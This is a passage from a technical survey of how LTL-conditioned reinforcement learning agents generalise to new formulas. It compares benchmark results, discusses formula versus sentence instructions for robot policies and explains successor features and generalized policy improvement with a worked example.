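*SpecRLBench*, which Guo and colleagues released in April 2026, compares five methods in LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a new environment with a simulated robot arm. The arm must reach or avoid coloured regions in space but never has to grasp anything. Different robots, sensors and zones bring the total to 19 variants. Every method trained for 15 million steps and used policy and value networks of the same size. The table gives success rates on formulas from the training distribution ("familiar") and outside it ("unfamiliar"), averaged over five trained agents. "Automaton embeddings" is the 2024 method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues.

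| Method | LetterWorld, familiar | LetterWorld, unfamiliar | ZoneEnv, familiar | ZoneEnv, unfamiliar | Arm, familiar | Arm, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Automaton embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
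| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same four people wrote SpecRLBench and developed GenZ-LTL, which has the highest success rate in every column. They ran the other teams' published code with some changes to the parameters. The environments also happen to suit GenZ-LTL. Each observation is already split into a part about the propositions and a part about the robot, which makes GenZ-LTL's observation reduction easy to apply. No move makes a later goal disappear, so an agent that sees only its current subgoal loses little.

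Formula length alone could explain much of the drop in success on unfamiliar formulas, though Guo and colleagues attribute it to representations that don't carry over to new automata and longer sequences. The familiar formulas have two or three subgoals, 2.6 on average, while the unfamiliar ones all have five. If DeepLTL had the same chance of completing every subgoal, its success rate of 0.83 on familiar formulas in LetterWorld would fall to 0.83^(5/2.6), or about 0.70, on unfamiliar ones, which matches its actual score. The same calculation gives 0.72 in ZoneEnv and 0.96 with the arm, where DeepLTL scored 0.71 and 0.95. GenZ-LTL's results also fit this pattern.

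Other methods did worse than formula length predicts. For automaton embeddings, length predicts success rates of 0.85 in ZoneEnv and 0.92 with the arm, but the actual rates were 0.69 and 0.75. For LTL2Action, it predicts 0.36 in LetterWorld, 0.35 in ZoneEnv and 0.15 with the arm, but the method almost never succeeded in any of them. LTL2Action also failed on 41% to 63% of runs with familiar formulas, so it had not learned its training tasks well.

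In LetterWorld, most of the additional failures on unfamiliar formulas are runs that neither finish the task nor break a rule. DeepLTL violated the specification in 3% of runs on both familiar and unfamiliar formulas, but its share of unfinished runs rose from 14% to 27% on the unfamiliar ones. Its successful runs on unfamiliar formulas took an average of 14 of the 75 allowed steps, so the agent probably got stuck in the unfinished runs rather than needing more time.

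### Longer sequences, more alternatives and more to avoid

A second experiment in SpecRLBench changes one feature of the formula at a time, using LetterWorld tasks with 2 to 10 subgoals. Charts from Guo and colleagues show that on tasks with nothing to avoid, LTL2Action, DeepLTL and automaton embeddings succeeded less often as the tasks got longer.

The researchers then added alternatives, for example changing "reach a, then l" to "reach a or b, then k or l". Successful runs often became shorter because the agent could choose the nearer letter, yet LTL2Action and DeepLTL succeeded less often. Since the tasks had become easier, this is better evidence of a problem with unfamiliar formulas than the main table. DeepLTL represents a set of labels by adding their vectors, so a set larger than any in its training may produce a sum it hasn't learned to use.

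StructLTL avoids this problem by using a separate sequence for each alternative, so the policy never has to handle an "or". It splits "reach a or b" into one sequence for reaching a and another for reaching b, and uses its value function to choose between them.

Adding letters to avoid makes a task harder because it blocks more of the grid. Violations rose substantially for every method except GenZ-LTL, which had the lowest violation rate but completed fewer tasks as the restrictions increased. All the methods took longer routes than necessary, which the researchers could measure exactly because a standard algorithm finds the shortest route on a grid.

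Jackermeier and colleagues ran a harder test of formula length. They trained agents on sequences of at most two steps, then gave them random tasks of the form F (ψ₁ ∧ F (ψ₂ ∧ …)) with up to 12 steps. Success fell as the tasks grew, but StructLTL did better than the other methods and still completed most tasks. The longer formulas took little extra time to process. In the warehouse, building the automaton took 0.35 seconds for two steps and 0.42 seconds for twelve.

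### New conjunctions

A policy that can carry a crate, carry a vase and enter region B may still fail when it has to do all three at once. To test this in their warehouse environment, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on conjunctions of at most two propositions and evaluated them on conjunctions of three. In this test, GenZ-LTL ran without its observation reduction.

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
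|---|---|---|---|
| Have the crate and vase in region A | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Have both in region B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Have both at the door | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Bring both to region A and put them down there | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Bring both to region B and put them down there | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Bring both to the door and put them down there | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The agent must put both objects down before it leaves the region. Results varied widely between training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals of GenZ-LTL and StructLTL overlap on the last task. DeepLTL clearly performs worse on all three delivery tasks.

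One of these tasks, "bring both to region B and put them down there", also appears in the main experiment, where training did include conjunctions of three. DeepLTL succeeded in 58% of runs in that experiment, compared with 11% after the restricted training. GenZ-LTL fell from 78% to 65% and StructLTL from 97% to 89%. The environment and the formula are the same in both experiments, so the change in training formulas probably caused DeepLTL's drop.

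DeepLTL's list of labels may explain why its performance drops most. In the warehouse, "carrying a crate and a vase" covers four labels, one for each of the three regions and one for being in none of them. The vector for "crate, vase and region B" therefore occurred only as part of a sum during the restricted training. StructLTL uses one vector for each proposition, so a conjunction of three is a slightly longer sum of vectors already used in training.

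### Tasks without end

SpecRLBench has three kinds of endless tasks. In response tasks, the agent must visit one place after each visit to another. In recurrence tasks, it must keep returning to certain places, and in persistence tasks, it must stay in one place for good. All three also forbid some places permanently. The table shows how often the agents entered a forbidden place.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
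|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| ZoneEnv, response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% |
| Arm, response | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Arm, recurrence | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Arm, persistence | 18% | 3% | 0% |

On familiar tasks that finish, DeepLTL broke a prohibition in 3% of LetterWorld runs and 9% of ZoneEnv runs. Some of the increase occurs because an agent that keeps moving has more chances to make a mistake.

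An agent can avoid violations without completing its task. On the arm's persistence tasks, GenZ-LTL never broke a prohibition but averaged only one visit to an accepting state. DeepLTL averaged 0.8 and GCRL-LTL 1.9. An arm that stayed in the right region would register a visit at every step, so none of the methods learned to hold the arm in place.

### New propositions: the 2020 experiments

LTL2Action's one-hot vectors have no position for a new symbol, and most later methods also learn a separate vector for each proposition or label. *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) studied agents that had to follow instructions about new objects. A program split each task into steps such as "get iron", "get iron or an axe" and "get something other than iron", and a network carried out one step at a time. Hill and colleagues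 had suggested that an agent needs around 100 training instructions to learn negation. León and colleagues trained on only six objects, or 20 for comparison.

In their Minecraft-like grid, the instruction was a picture of the target object, shown above the map. Agents can score well on such maps without following instructions, just by collecting objects quickly, so the researchers also used maps with two objects, one worth +1 and the other −1. A "reliable" instruction pointed to the good object and a "deceptive" one to the bad object. An agent that follows instructions should score high with reliable instructions and low with deceptive ones.

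The table gives average rewards for three image-processing networks after training on six objects. All the test objects were new, and a random walker would score 1.

| Network | Ordinary maps | "Something other than X", reliable | "Something other than X", deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network for Atari games | 2.87 | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| ResNet | 2.72 | 3.52 | 3.49 |
| Network aligned with the grid | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.44 |

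The first two networks scored higher on ordinary maps, but only the third followed the instruction. Its output has one cell for each tile of the map, so the network processes every object separately. With 20 training objects, its scores were 4.40 and 0.14.

Alignment mattered even when León and colleagues froze the image-processing layers at random values; the results with six objects were 2.23 and 1.04. The Atari network also followed negated instructions in a second grid world, where the tile size happened to suit it. But that test gave the instructions through a separate channel instead of a picture, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

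The aligned network also followed "or" instructions, scoring 2.23 and 0.57 after training on six objects, although results varied greatly between training runs. On longer instructions about new objects, it scored 7.45 after training on 20 objects, compared with 2.99 for the Atari network.

These results cover a narrow form of negation. "Something other than wood" requires the agent to fetch a different object, while ¬wood U iron requires it to avoid wood on its way to iron. The alignment method also depends on a regular grid with a known tile size.

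### PlatoLTL: propositions with parameters

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats each proposition as a template, called a predicate, with numbers filled in. For example, at(r, g, b) is true when the robot is in a zone whose colour has those red, green and blue values. Each choice of values gives a different proposition, so the vocabulary is unlimited.

One could divide each value into bins and learn a vector for every combination. But ten bins for each of three values already give 1,000 propositions, and training on one says nothing about its neighbours. PlatoLTL instead has one small network φ_f for each predicate f, which computes the vector from the parameters x:

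vector of f(x) = φ_f(x)

Similar colours can then get similar vectors. The rest of the agent stays the same. Cloete and colleagues used StructLTL in their main experiments and also applied the method to LTL2Action.

PlatoLTL was tested on a four-legged robot moving among coloured zones, an agent in a grid world with numbered coordinates, a pair of drones, and a robot arm that moves cubes. The tasks included new combinations of goals and prohibitions. PlatoLTL succeeded in 95% to almost 100% of runs with the four-legged robot and 86% to almost 100% in the grid world. Three alternatives generally did substantially worse: grouping parameter values into bins, adding the parameters to the observation, and using them to adjust how the network processes the observation. Bins were most competitive in the grid world, where they matched the grid cells.

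With the drones and the arm, the new vectors were not enough. An arm that moves at random practically never holds the right cube at the right position and angle, so it never receives a reward to learn from. The researchers added a bonus at each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is higher when the agent is closer to its current subgoal and lower when it is closer to something forbidden. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so they help the agent explore without changing which policy is best.

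For a conjunction such as "hold the cube at position x", a simple measure of closeness pulls the gripper towards a point between the cube and x. PlatoLTL instead rewards grasping first and carrying second, because a grasp normally lasts while the arm moves. A person has to specify which predicates last in this way. The bonus raised the arm's success rates from near zero to between 76% and 97%, and the drones reached 84% to 96% with it. It made little difference for the four-legged robot or in the grid world, so the results there come from the vectors.

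PlatoLTL handles new values of known predicates, such as a new colour within the range that training covers, but a new predicate such as "the door is locked" would still require training. Cloete and colleagues also don't expect any benefit where nearby parameter values have nothing in common.

GenZ-LTL's observation reduction is another way to handle unseen propositions, because the policy can pursue a new colour as long as the sensor measures the distance to it as it does for the other colours. However, Guo and colleagues list unseen propositions as an open problem in SpecRLBench.

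### Moving zones and several robots

Agents succeeded less often and committed more violations in SpecRLBench's harder environments, such as those with moving zones or camera images. But these tests used only familiar formulas, so they don't show how an agent would handle a new formula among moving zones.

The tests with two robots used policies trained with one robot. A central program builds the automaton for the whole team's task, picks the shortest path to success and gives each robot its share. Guo and colleagues left out LTL2Action and automaton embeddings because it is unclear how to split a team's task for those methods. They also ignored collisions.

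| Team task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate task for each robot | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Shared goals, such as both robots in blue at once | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| A mixture | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

All three methods did worst on shared goals. The policies have no information about the other robot's progress, so a robot cannot decide to wait for its partner. On endless team tasks, GenZ-LTL broke a prohibition in 6% to 8% of runs, GCRL-LTL in 25% to 27% and DeepLTL in 17% to 48%.

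### Why published rankings disagree

When Vaezipoor and colleagues tested LTL2Action on six-step avoidance tasks in LetterWorld, it earned an average reward of 0.99. In Abate and colleagues' SemLTL tests, LTL2Action succeeded in 12% to 74% of LetterWorld runs, depending on the task. In SpecRLBench, it succeeded in 1% of runs with unfamiliar formulas. The three tests use essentially the same grid but differ in several other ways.

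The formulas are probably the most important difference. The six-step tasks use the same operators in the same pattern as the training tasks. SpecRLBench's unfamiliar formulas mix "until" and "eventually" at several levels, and LTL2Action has to learn from rewards what these combinations mean. Many of SemLTL's tasks are long but offer a choice of sequences, so the agent has to complete only one sequence. This may be why LTL2Action scored higher on SemLTL's tasks than on SpecRLBench's.

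Training also differs across the studies. SemLTL's tests use a curriculum that starts with simple formulas. Jackermeier and colleagues found that LTL2Action did better with a curriculum but needed varied formulas from the start so that training covered all the operators. Their agents trained for 20 million steps in ZoneEnv and 200 million in the warehouse, compared with 15 million in SpecRLBench.

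The ranking of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL can also reverse between benchmarks. On tasks that require the robot to stay in one zone for good, GenZ-LTL averaged 8,042 accepting visits in SpecRLBench, while DeepLTL averaged 7,039. In the ZoneEnv variant used by Jackermeier and colleagues, where runs last 1,000 steps, DeepLTL averaged 563 visits on "stay in red for good", while GenZ-LTL averaged 412. Their curriculum for DeepLTL included practice at staying in place for up to 60 steps. SpecRLBench also counts visits only in runs without a violation, so its averages don't show the full effect of breaking rules.

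Each group's newest method performs best in that group's own tests. Jackermeier and Abate worked on DeepLTL, SemLTL, StructLTL and PlatoLTL, and the SpecRLBench team developed GenZ-LTL. This can happen without any unfairness, because researchers choose environments that show the problem they set out to solve, such as purple zones that remove green ones or long lists of things to avoid. A method's rank is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a different kind of environment.

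### Which causes have experiments confirmed?

The evidence is strongest for narrow training as a cause of failure. DeepLTL's success rate on the crate-and-vase delivery fell sharply when training left out conjunctions of three. León and colleagues similarly found that the aligned network followed negated instructions more reliably after training on 20 objects than on six.

It is less certain that unfamiliar embeddings cause the failures. The tests with extra alternatives suggest that they do, but none of these experiments measured whether agents fail more often on formulas whose embeddings are further from those in training. When Jackermeier and colleagues replaced StructLTL's formula encoder with a GRU or a graph network, average success on their main warehouse tasks fell, but this may reflect how well the agents learned rather than how well they generalized.

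Guo and colleagues blame the violations of GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL on the thresholds these methods use to decide when to enforce a prohibition. A threshold that suits one formula may be wrong for another. This explanation is plausible, but SpecRLBench doesn't isolate the effect of thresholds. GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL in its hard safety constraint, its reduced observations and its single subgoal, and any of these could lower the violation rate. StructLTL has neither a threshold nor a hard constraint, only a penalty of −1. Jackermeier and colleagues report that it generally violated specifications less often than the methods they compared it with, including GenZ-LTL.

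When the same researchers removed GenZ-LTL's reduced observations, its accepting visits on "stay in red for good" fell from 412 to 43. On "keep returning to red, green and yellow", it completed 2.0 rounds instead of 4.4. Much of GenZ-LTL's advantage on new formulas may therefore depend on whether someone can write such a reduction by hand for the environment.

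## Should the instruction be a formula or a sentence?

Most people would rather give a robot instructions in English than write ¬y U (g ∧ F b). Writing an English sentence takes no expertise, and the sentence can mention things for which nobody has defined a proposition. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that selected a suitable reagent to test whether a solution was alkaline. A formula could express this task only if someone had first supplied the right propositions and a way to detect them.

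Formulas are more convenient for training because each has one meaning and a program can compute its reward. A program can also generate as many random formulas as training requires. A sentence can be ambiguous. For example, the English version of the running example doesn't specify when the ban on yellow ends. Before an agent can learn from a sentence, someone has to demonstrate the task or write a test for success.

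The difference between formulas and sentences is smaller when the sentences follow a template. BabyAI, a grid world, gives instructions such as "pick up the red key" in a small artificial subset of English, and its simulator checks success automatically, so the instructions are almost formulas written in English words.

### Ground-Compose-Reinforce: learning the symbols first

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, tested whether an agent does better if it learns only what individual symbols mean and leaves the rest to logic. Their tasks are reward machines, which are automata that give rewards on their transitions. The method has three steps:

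1. A network learns to predict which propositions are true, using recorded runs with a label for every step.
2. A second network learns from the same recordings how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and how close it is to making it false.
3. For each new task, the agent practises in the environment and calculates its own rewards from the predicted labels and the reward machine. It gets extra reward for progress, based on the second network.

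The program estimates progress towards "red and triangle" by taking the smaller of the two values, and towards "red or triangle" by taking the larger. The "and" estimate can be too high, because an agent close to both a red circle and a green triangle may be far from the nearest red triangle.

The method is not zero-shot, because each task takes between 2.5 million and 20 million steps of practice. Only the ability to judge success carries over to new tasks.

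The first test environment, GeoGrid, is an 8 × 8 grid with six coloured shapes and five propositions. Its recordings were 5,000 runs of 100 random actions each. The second environment, DrawerWorld, has a simulated robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes. The researchers recorded 350 runs by controlling the gripper themselves, and never deliberately handled more than one box in a run.

The table compares the average total reward of the method with that of three end-to-end alternatives, and the last column gives the average for the recordings. "LTL imitation" copies the recorded actions, given an LTL formula that describes the run. "Task imitation" copies runs that earned a reward on one of the test tasks. The "reward model" learns to predict the rewards of the test tasks, and those predictions are then used to train a policy.

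| Task | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | LTL imitation | Task imitation | Reward model | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The same, as often as possible | 5.36 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| All six objects, in order of colour | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Red, blue, green, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.85 | −0.14 | −0.84 |
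| Hold up the red box | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.7 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which happens in none of the recordings.

The two imitation methods were weak competitors. In GeoGrid they scored almost the same as the recordings, as expected, since a network that copies random actions will act randomly whatever its instruction. The reward model is a fairer comparison because its policy also learned through practice. Its failure in GeoGrid was probably due to the small number of successes in the recordings. This supports learning symbols separately when data are scarce, but it is not evidence against English instructions, because one of the three methods took LTL formulas and the other two took no instructions.

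### Adding a formula to a text game

In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a formula alongside ordinary text. The agent plays cooking games, where it reads descriptions and chooses commands to prepare a recipe from a cookbook. The researchers started with GATA, an existing agent that maintains a graph of facts about the game. Removing the instructions from GATA's text barely changed its performance. GATA opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games, and forcing it to do so at the start did not help.

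The LTL-GATA agent also receives a formula, such as "eventually player_has_pepper and eventually pepper_is_cut". A hand-written program extracts the formula from the game's text, and GATA's graph supplies the labels. LTL-GATA maintained its performance on recipes that required both cutting and cooking, where the other agents did much worse.

The wording of the formula probably had little to do with this. LTL-GATA reads the formula as a string of words, and it did about equally well with the propositions split into ordinary words, as in "eventually player has pepper". The benefit came from what a program could do with the formula. Without progression, LTL-GATA did worse than GATA. It also fell back to GATA's level without both the reward for completing formulas and the rule that ends the game after a violation, because the agent then had no incentive to open the cookbook.

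### Translating sentences into combinations of skills

In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) keep the sentence as the instruction but use stored value functions to carry it out. Their agent, CERLLA, works in a version of BabyAI with objects of three shapes and six colours. It first learns nine value functions, one for each shape and each colour. GPT-4 then translates an instruction such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball" into the formula red ∧ ¬ball, and a program combines the value functions accordingly.

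GPT-4 gets only the names "Symbol_0" to "Symbol_8" for the value functions, so it has to work out their meanings by trial and error. It proposes ten expressions for a sentence, and the agent tries each one in 100 episodes. Expressions that succeed at least 92% of the time become examples in later prompts.

CERLLA reached a 92% success rate on 162 tasks, matching an agent given the correct expressions. It trained for 19 million steps to learn the value functions and another 0.6 million with sentences. A single network that took the sentence as input reached about 80% after 21 million steps. In a second experiment, the agents trained on half of the tasks. CERLLA did about as well on the other half, but the single network did noticeably worse. CERLLA's advantage depended on the language model, and with GPT-3.5 it did no better than the single network on the full set of tasks.

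Both agents received the same sentences, so the difference comes from how they processed them. Both relied on the simulator to report whether they had picked up a correct object. The tasks were simpler than most LTL tasks, because each required only one object and involved no ordering.

### Robot policies that take sentences

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) map camera images and a sentence to robot movements. They usually learn from demonstrations, in which the image alone often reveals the task.

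Several studies have tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction with nonsense such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) left the instruction blank, and the success rate of the model OpenVLA-OFT stayed about the same on tasks with different objects. In *DeRail* (2026), the same model completed 96.2% of these tasks when the instruction was "remain still".

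The instruction matters more in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. When the instruction was replaced, the models in *DeRail* completed the original task in only 1.6% to 12.8% of runs. Models also differ in how much they rely on language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that with unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs on the tasks with different objects, while π0.5 succeeded in 62% to 72%. A high score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

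*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on new combinations of cubes and plates. Four cubes and four plates in the same four colours give 16 possible instructions of the form "pick the blue cube and place it on the green plate". The researchers demonstrated only the four that pair a cube with a plate of its own colour, 50 times each, and tested the models on all 16. A harder version added a button to press. The table gives the range of results across the three models.

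| Training method | Demonstrated pairs | New pairs | New combinations with a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99–100% | 1–8% | 0.3–1% |
| Separate skills, run in sequence | about 100% | 13–26% | 0.3–6% |
| CRAFT | 94–99% | 64–84% | 32–63% |

The cube and plate were always the same colour in the demonstrations, so a network could imitate the demonstrations without using the plate colour given in the sentence. When an ordinarily fine-tuned model on a real robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it put the cube on the blue plate.

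CRAFT, the researchers' own method, pairs an image from one demonstration with a new instruction. No recording shows the right movements for this pair, but another demonstration shows the skill the instruction requires. CRAFT trains the network so that its representation of the required skill also produces the right movements in that other demonstration. On the real robot, it raised success on new pairs from 9 of 60 trials to 43 of 60.

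A policy that takes formulas would probably learn the same shortcut if it were trained on four matching pairs. LTL2Action avoids it by drawing a random formula and a random layout for every episode, so the formula is the only clue to the task. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) also links these failures to training data, and separates the effect of new instructions from the effect of the new situations they lead to.

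Robots that fail on new combinations often still have the necessary motor skills. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, found that VLAs often go to the wrong target but can still manipulate the right one once they are near it. Guiding them to the right target raised success rates in simulation by up to 56.8 percentage points.

A policy can struggle when one instruction combines several tasks, even if each task is familiar. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in over 80% of runs on each of two tasks and could do one after the other when given separate instructions, but it failed when a single instruction contained both. Giving the instructions one at a time is a manual version of what progression does for a formula.

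These failures are not inherent to sentence instructions. On LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 0.75% of runs and the model trained by Tang and colleagues succeeded in 57.4%, though both take sentences. π0.5 learned from demonstrations, while Tang and colleagues' model is a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference matters most. The reinforcement learning also relied on a simulator that could report whether each training task had succeeded.

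### What is due to the language itself?

None of these experiments trains the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with formulas and once with equivalent sentences. The cooking games come closest, and they suggest that a formula helps mainly because a program can calculate rewards and remaining tasks from it. This advantage comes from the formal language, because an ambiguous sentence doesn't determine the rewards or the remaining tasks.

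The failures on new cube-and-plate pairs come mostly from the data. Formulas help here only indirectly, by making varied training tasks easy to generate.

The open vocabulary of sentences depends on pretraining. A robot can act on the word "alkaline" only if its model has learned about alkaline solutions. Formulas can use some of the same knowledge. LTL-GATA, for example, builds the vector for "player_has_pepper" by averaging the vectors of the three words.

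Access to a labelling function is a separate matter. Pannacci and colleagues trained an agent without true labels, and it could still follow formulas. But the environment rewarded the agent during training for satisfying the formula, so something had to recognise when the formula was satisfied.

### Letting a language model write the formula

A hybrid system could combine the advantages of sentences and formulas by having a language model translate the sentence into a formula or automaton, which a specification-conditioned policy then carries out.

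Translation already works well on short, clear descriptions. In the cooking games, the largest GPT-3 model translated 93.2% of 234 texts exactly after seeing six examples, though a smaller version got every one wrong. Li and colleagues asked two later models to write reward machines for the four GeoGrid tasks, five times each. OpenAI's o3 got all 20 right, and GPT-4o got 15 right. GPT-4o's five failures were all on the task with six objects, and each had one wrong transition.

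*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) also automates the labels. A language model writes the propositions and the reward machine, and a vision-language model classifies each proposition as true or false from images. The language model produced a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed, so a program could detect them and rerun the model. A well-formed machine with one wrong transition is more dangerous, because it looks valid and rewards the wrong behaviour.

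Even a perfect translator can't correct a mistake in the sentence. The GeoGrid task with forbidden triangles requires the order red, blue, green, but the English description that Li and colleagues gave the language models lists red, green, blue, so a faithful translation describes a different task.

Labels are another source of error. The next table gives success rates in a simulated scene with a robot arm. In the first column, a vision-language model judges from images whether the whole task is complete. With RM-VLM, the model judges one proposition at a time, and the last column shows RM-VLM with true labels.

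| Task | Judging the whole task | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RM-VLM did much worse than the version with true labels on only one task, which requires recognising a closed drawer and window. It limits the damage from wrong labels by keeping a probability for each state of the reward machine. It also uses physical constraints, such as that a locked drawer can't open, so a false "drawer open" label can't complete the task while the drawer is locked. Treating every label as correct reduced success at opening the drawer and window from 0.98 to 0.59. However, the method needs some recordings with true labels to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

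These success rates don't include translation errors, because Parac and colleagues trained the policies with reward machines written by experts. They also trained a separate policy for each task and left a single policy for many tasks to future work. Such a policy would add another source of error, since a translator may produce correct formulas that are unlike any it was trained on.

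## What can be reused when rewards are weighted sums?

A specification-conditioned policy stores everything it learns in one network, so it is hard to predict which new formulas it will handle. An alternative is to store separate pieces of knowledge and combine them by arithmetic, which lets researchers prove properties of the result. The simplest case is a family of tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of the same few quantities.

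### Successor features

Suppose a robot collects copper and tin, and the prices change from day to day. The environment stays the same and only the reward changes. The features φ(s, a, s′) are a list of numbers that describes one step, here the kilograms of copper and tin collected. If w is the list of prices, the reward is the dot product φ · w, or φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to split a policy's value into two parts. The prices are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

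Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The successor features of a policy π, written as the vector ψ^π(s, a), are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If those totals are 3 kilograms of copper and 1 of tin, the policy's value is 3w₁ + w₂ for any prices w₁ and w₂. One dot product therefore evaluates an old policy on a new task without further training.

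Successor features obey the same recursion as an ordinary value function, with φ in place of the reward:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

Standard reinforcement learning methods can therefore learn them, as long as the agent observes the features during training.

Any single reward can be written as a weighted sum of features, because one can make the reward itself a feature. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) uses the rewards of the training tasks as features in this way. The assumption becomes restrictive when a few features have to express the rewards of many tasks.

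### Generalized policy improvement

The dot product gives the value of an old policy, which may be a poor policy for the new prices. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) combines several old policies π₁, …, πₙ into a better one. In each state, the agent evaluates every stored policy on the new task and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w

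By the GPI theorem, this policy does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state. If the stored values are wrong by at most ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). At ZoneEnv's γ of 0.998, an error of 0.001 weakens it by 1, the full reward for completing a task in LTL2Action.

A further theorem by Barreto and colleagues limits how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy. If each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for its own weighting wⱼ, the loss on a new weighting w is at most

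2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The loss is therefore small if the agent has already solved a task with nearly the same weights.

### A worked example

The robot starts at a junction. A store on the left holds 1 kilogram of copper and a store on the right holds 1 kilogram of tin. An empty hall is straight ahead, and a third store behind it holds 0.75 kilograms of each metal. Each move takes one step, entering a store ends the episode, and γ is 0.9.

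The robot has stored two policies, a copper policy that is optimal for the prices (1, 0) and a tin policy that is optimal for (0, 1). Under the copper policy, the robot goes from the hall back to the junction and then left, because a kilogram of copper one step later is worth 0.9 and the third store holds only 0.75. Under the tin policy, it also turns back.

Now both prices are 0.5. The last column gives the higher of the two policies' values.

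| Position and move | ψ, copper policy | ψ, tin policy | Value at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| Junction, right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Junction, ahead | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.405 |
| Hall, back | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.45 |
| Hall, ahead | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |

If the robot starts in the hall, GPI sends it ahead and it earns 0.75, whereas both stored policies would turn back and earn 0.45.

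From the junction, GPI goes left or right and earns 0.50. The best plan is to go ahead twice, which earns 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. GPI does not find this plan because it values each move as if the robot would then follow one of the two stored policies, and both would turn back in the hall.

The actual loss is 0.175, but the theorem's bound is about 15, which is uninformative because no run can earn more than 0.75. The bound is this loose because the new weighting is far from both stored ones.

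*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same three payoffs to show this weakness and describes GPI as pessimistic. In its simulations with a version of GPI, a moving point and a robot arm mostly went for one of the single rewards. A simulated ant usually found the compromise, so the failure depends on the layout and the body as well as the payoffs.

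Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, evaluate the stored policies and also policies that switch from one to another partway through, without extra training. GPI over this larger set has a stronger guarantee, but it would not help the robot at the junction, because no mixture of the two policies ever continues past the hall.

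### Which logical tasks are weighted sums?

For a logical task, the features have to come from the propositions. An unordered task, such as "be in region B while carrying a crate", can be given a reward of 1 for every step on which the condition holds.

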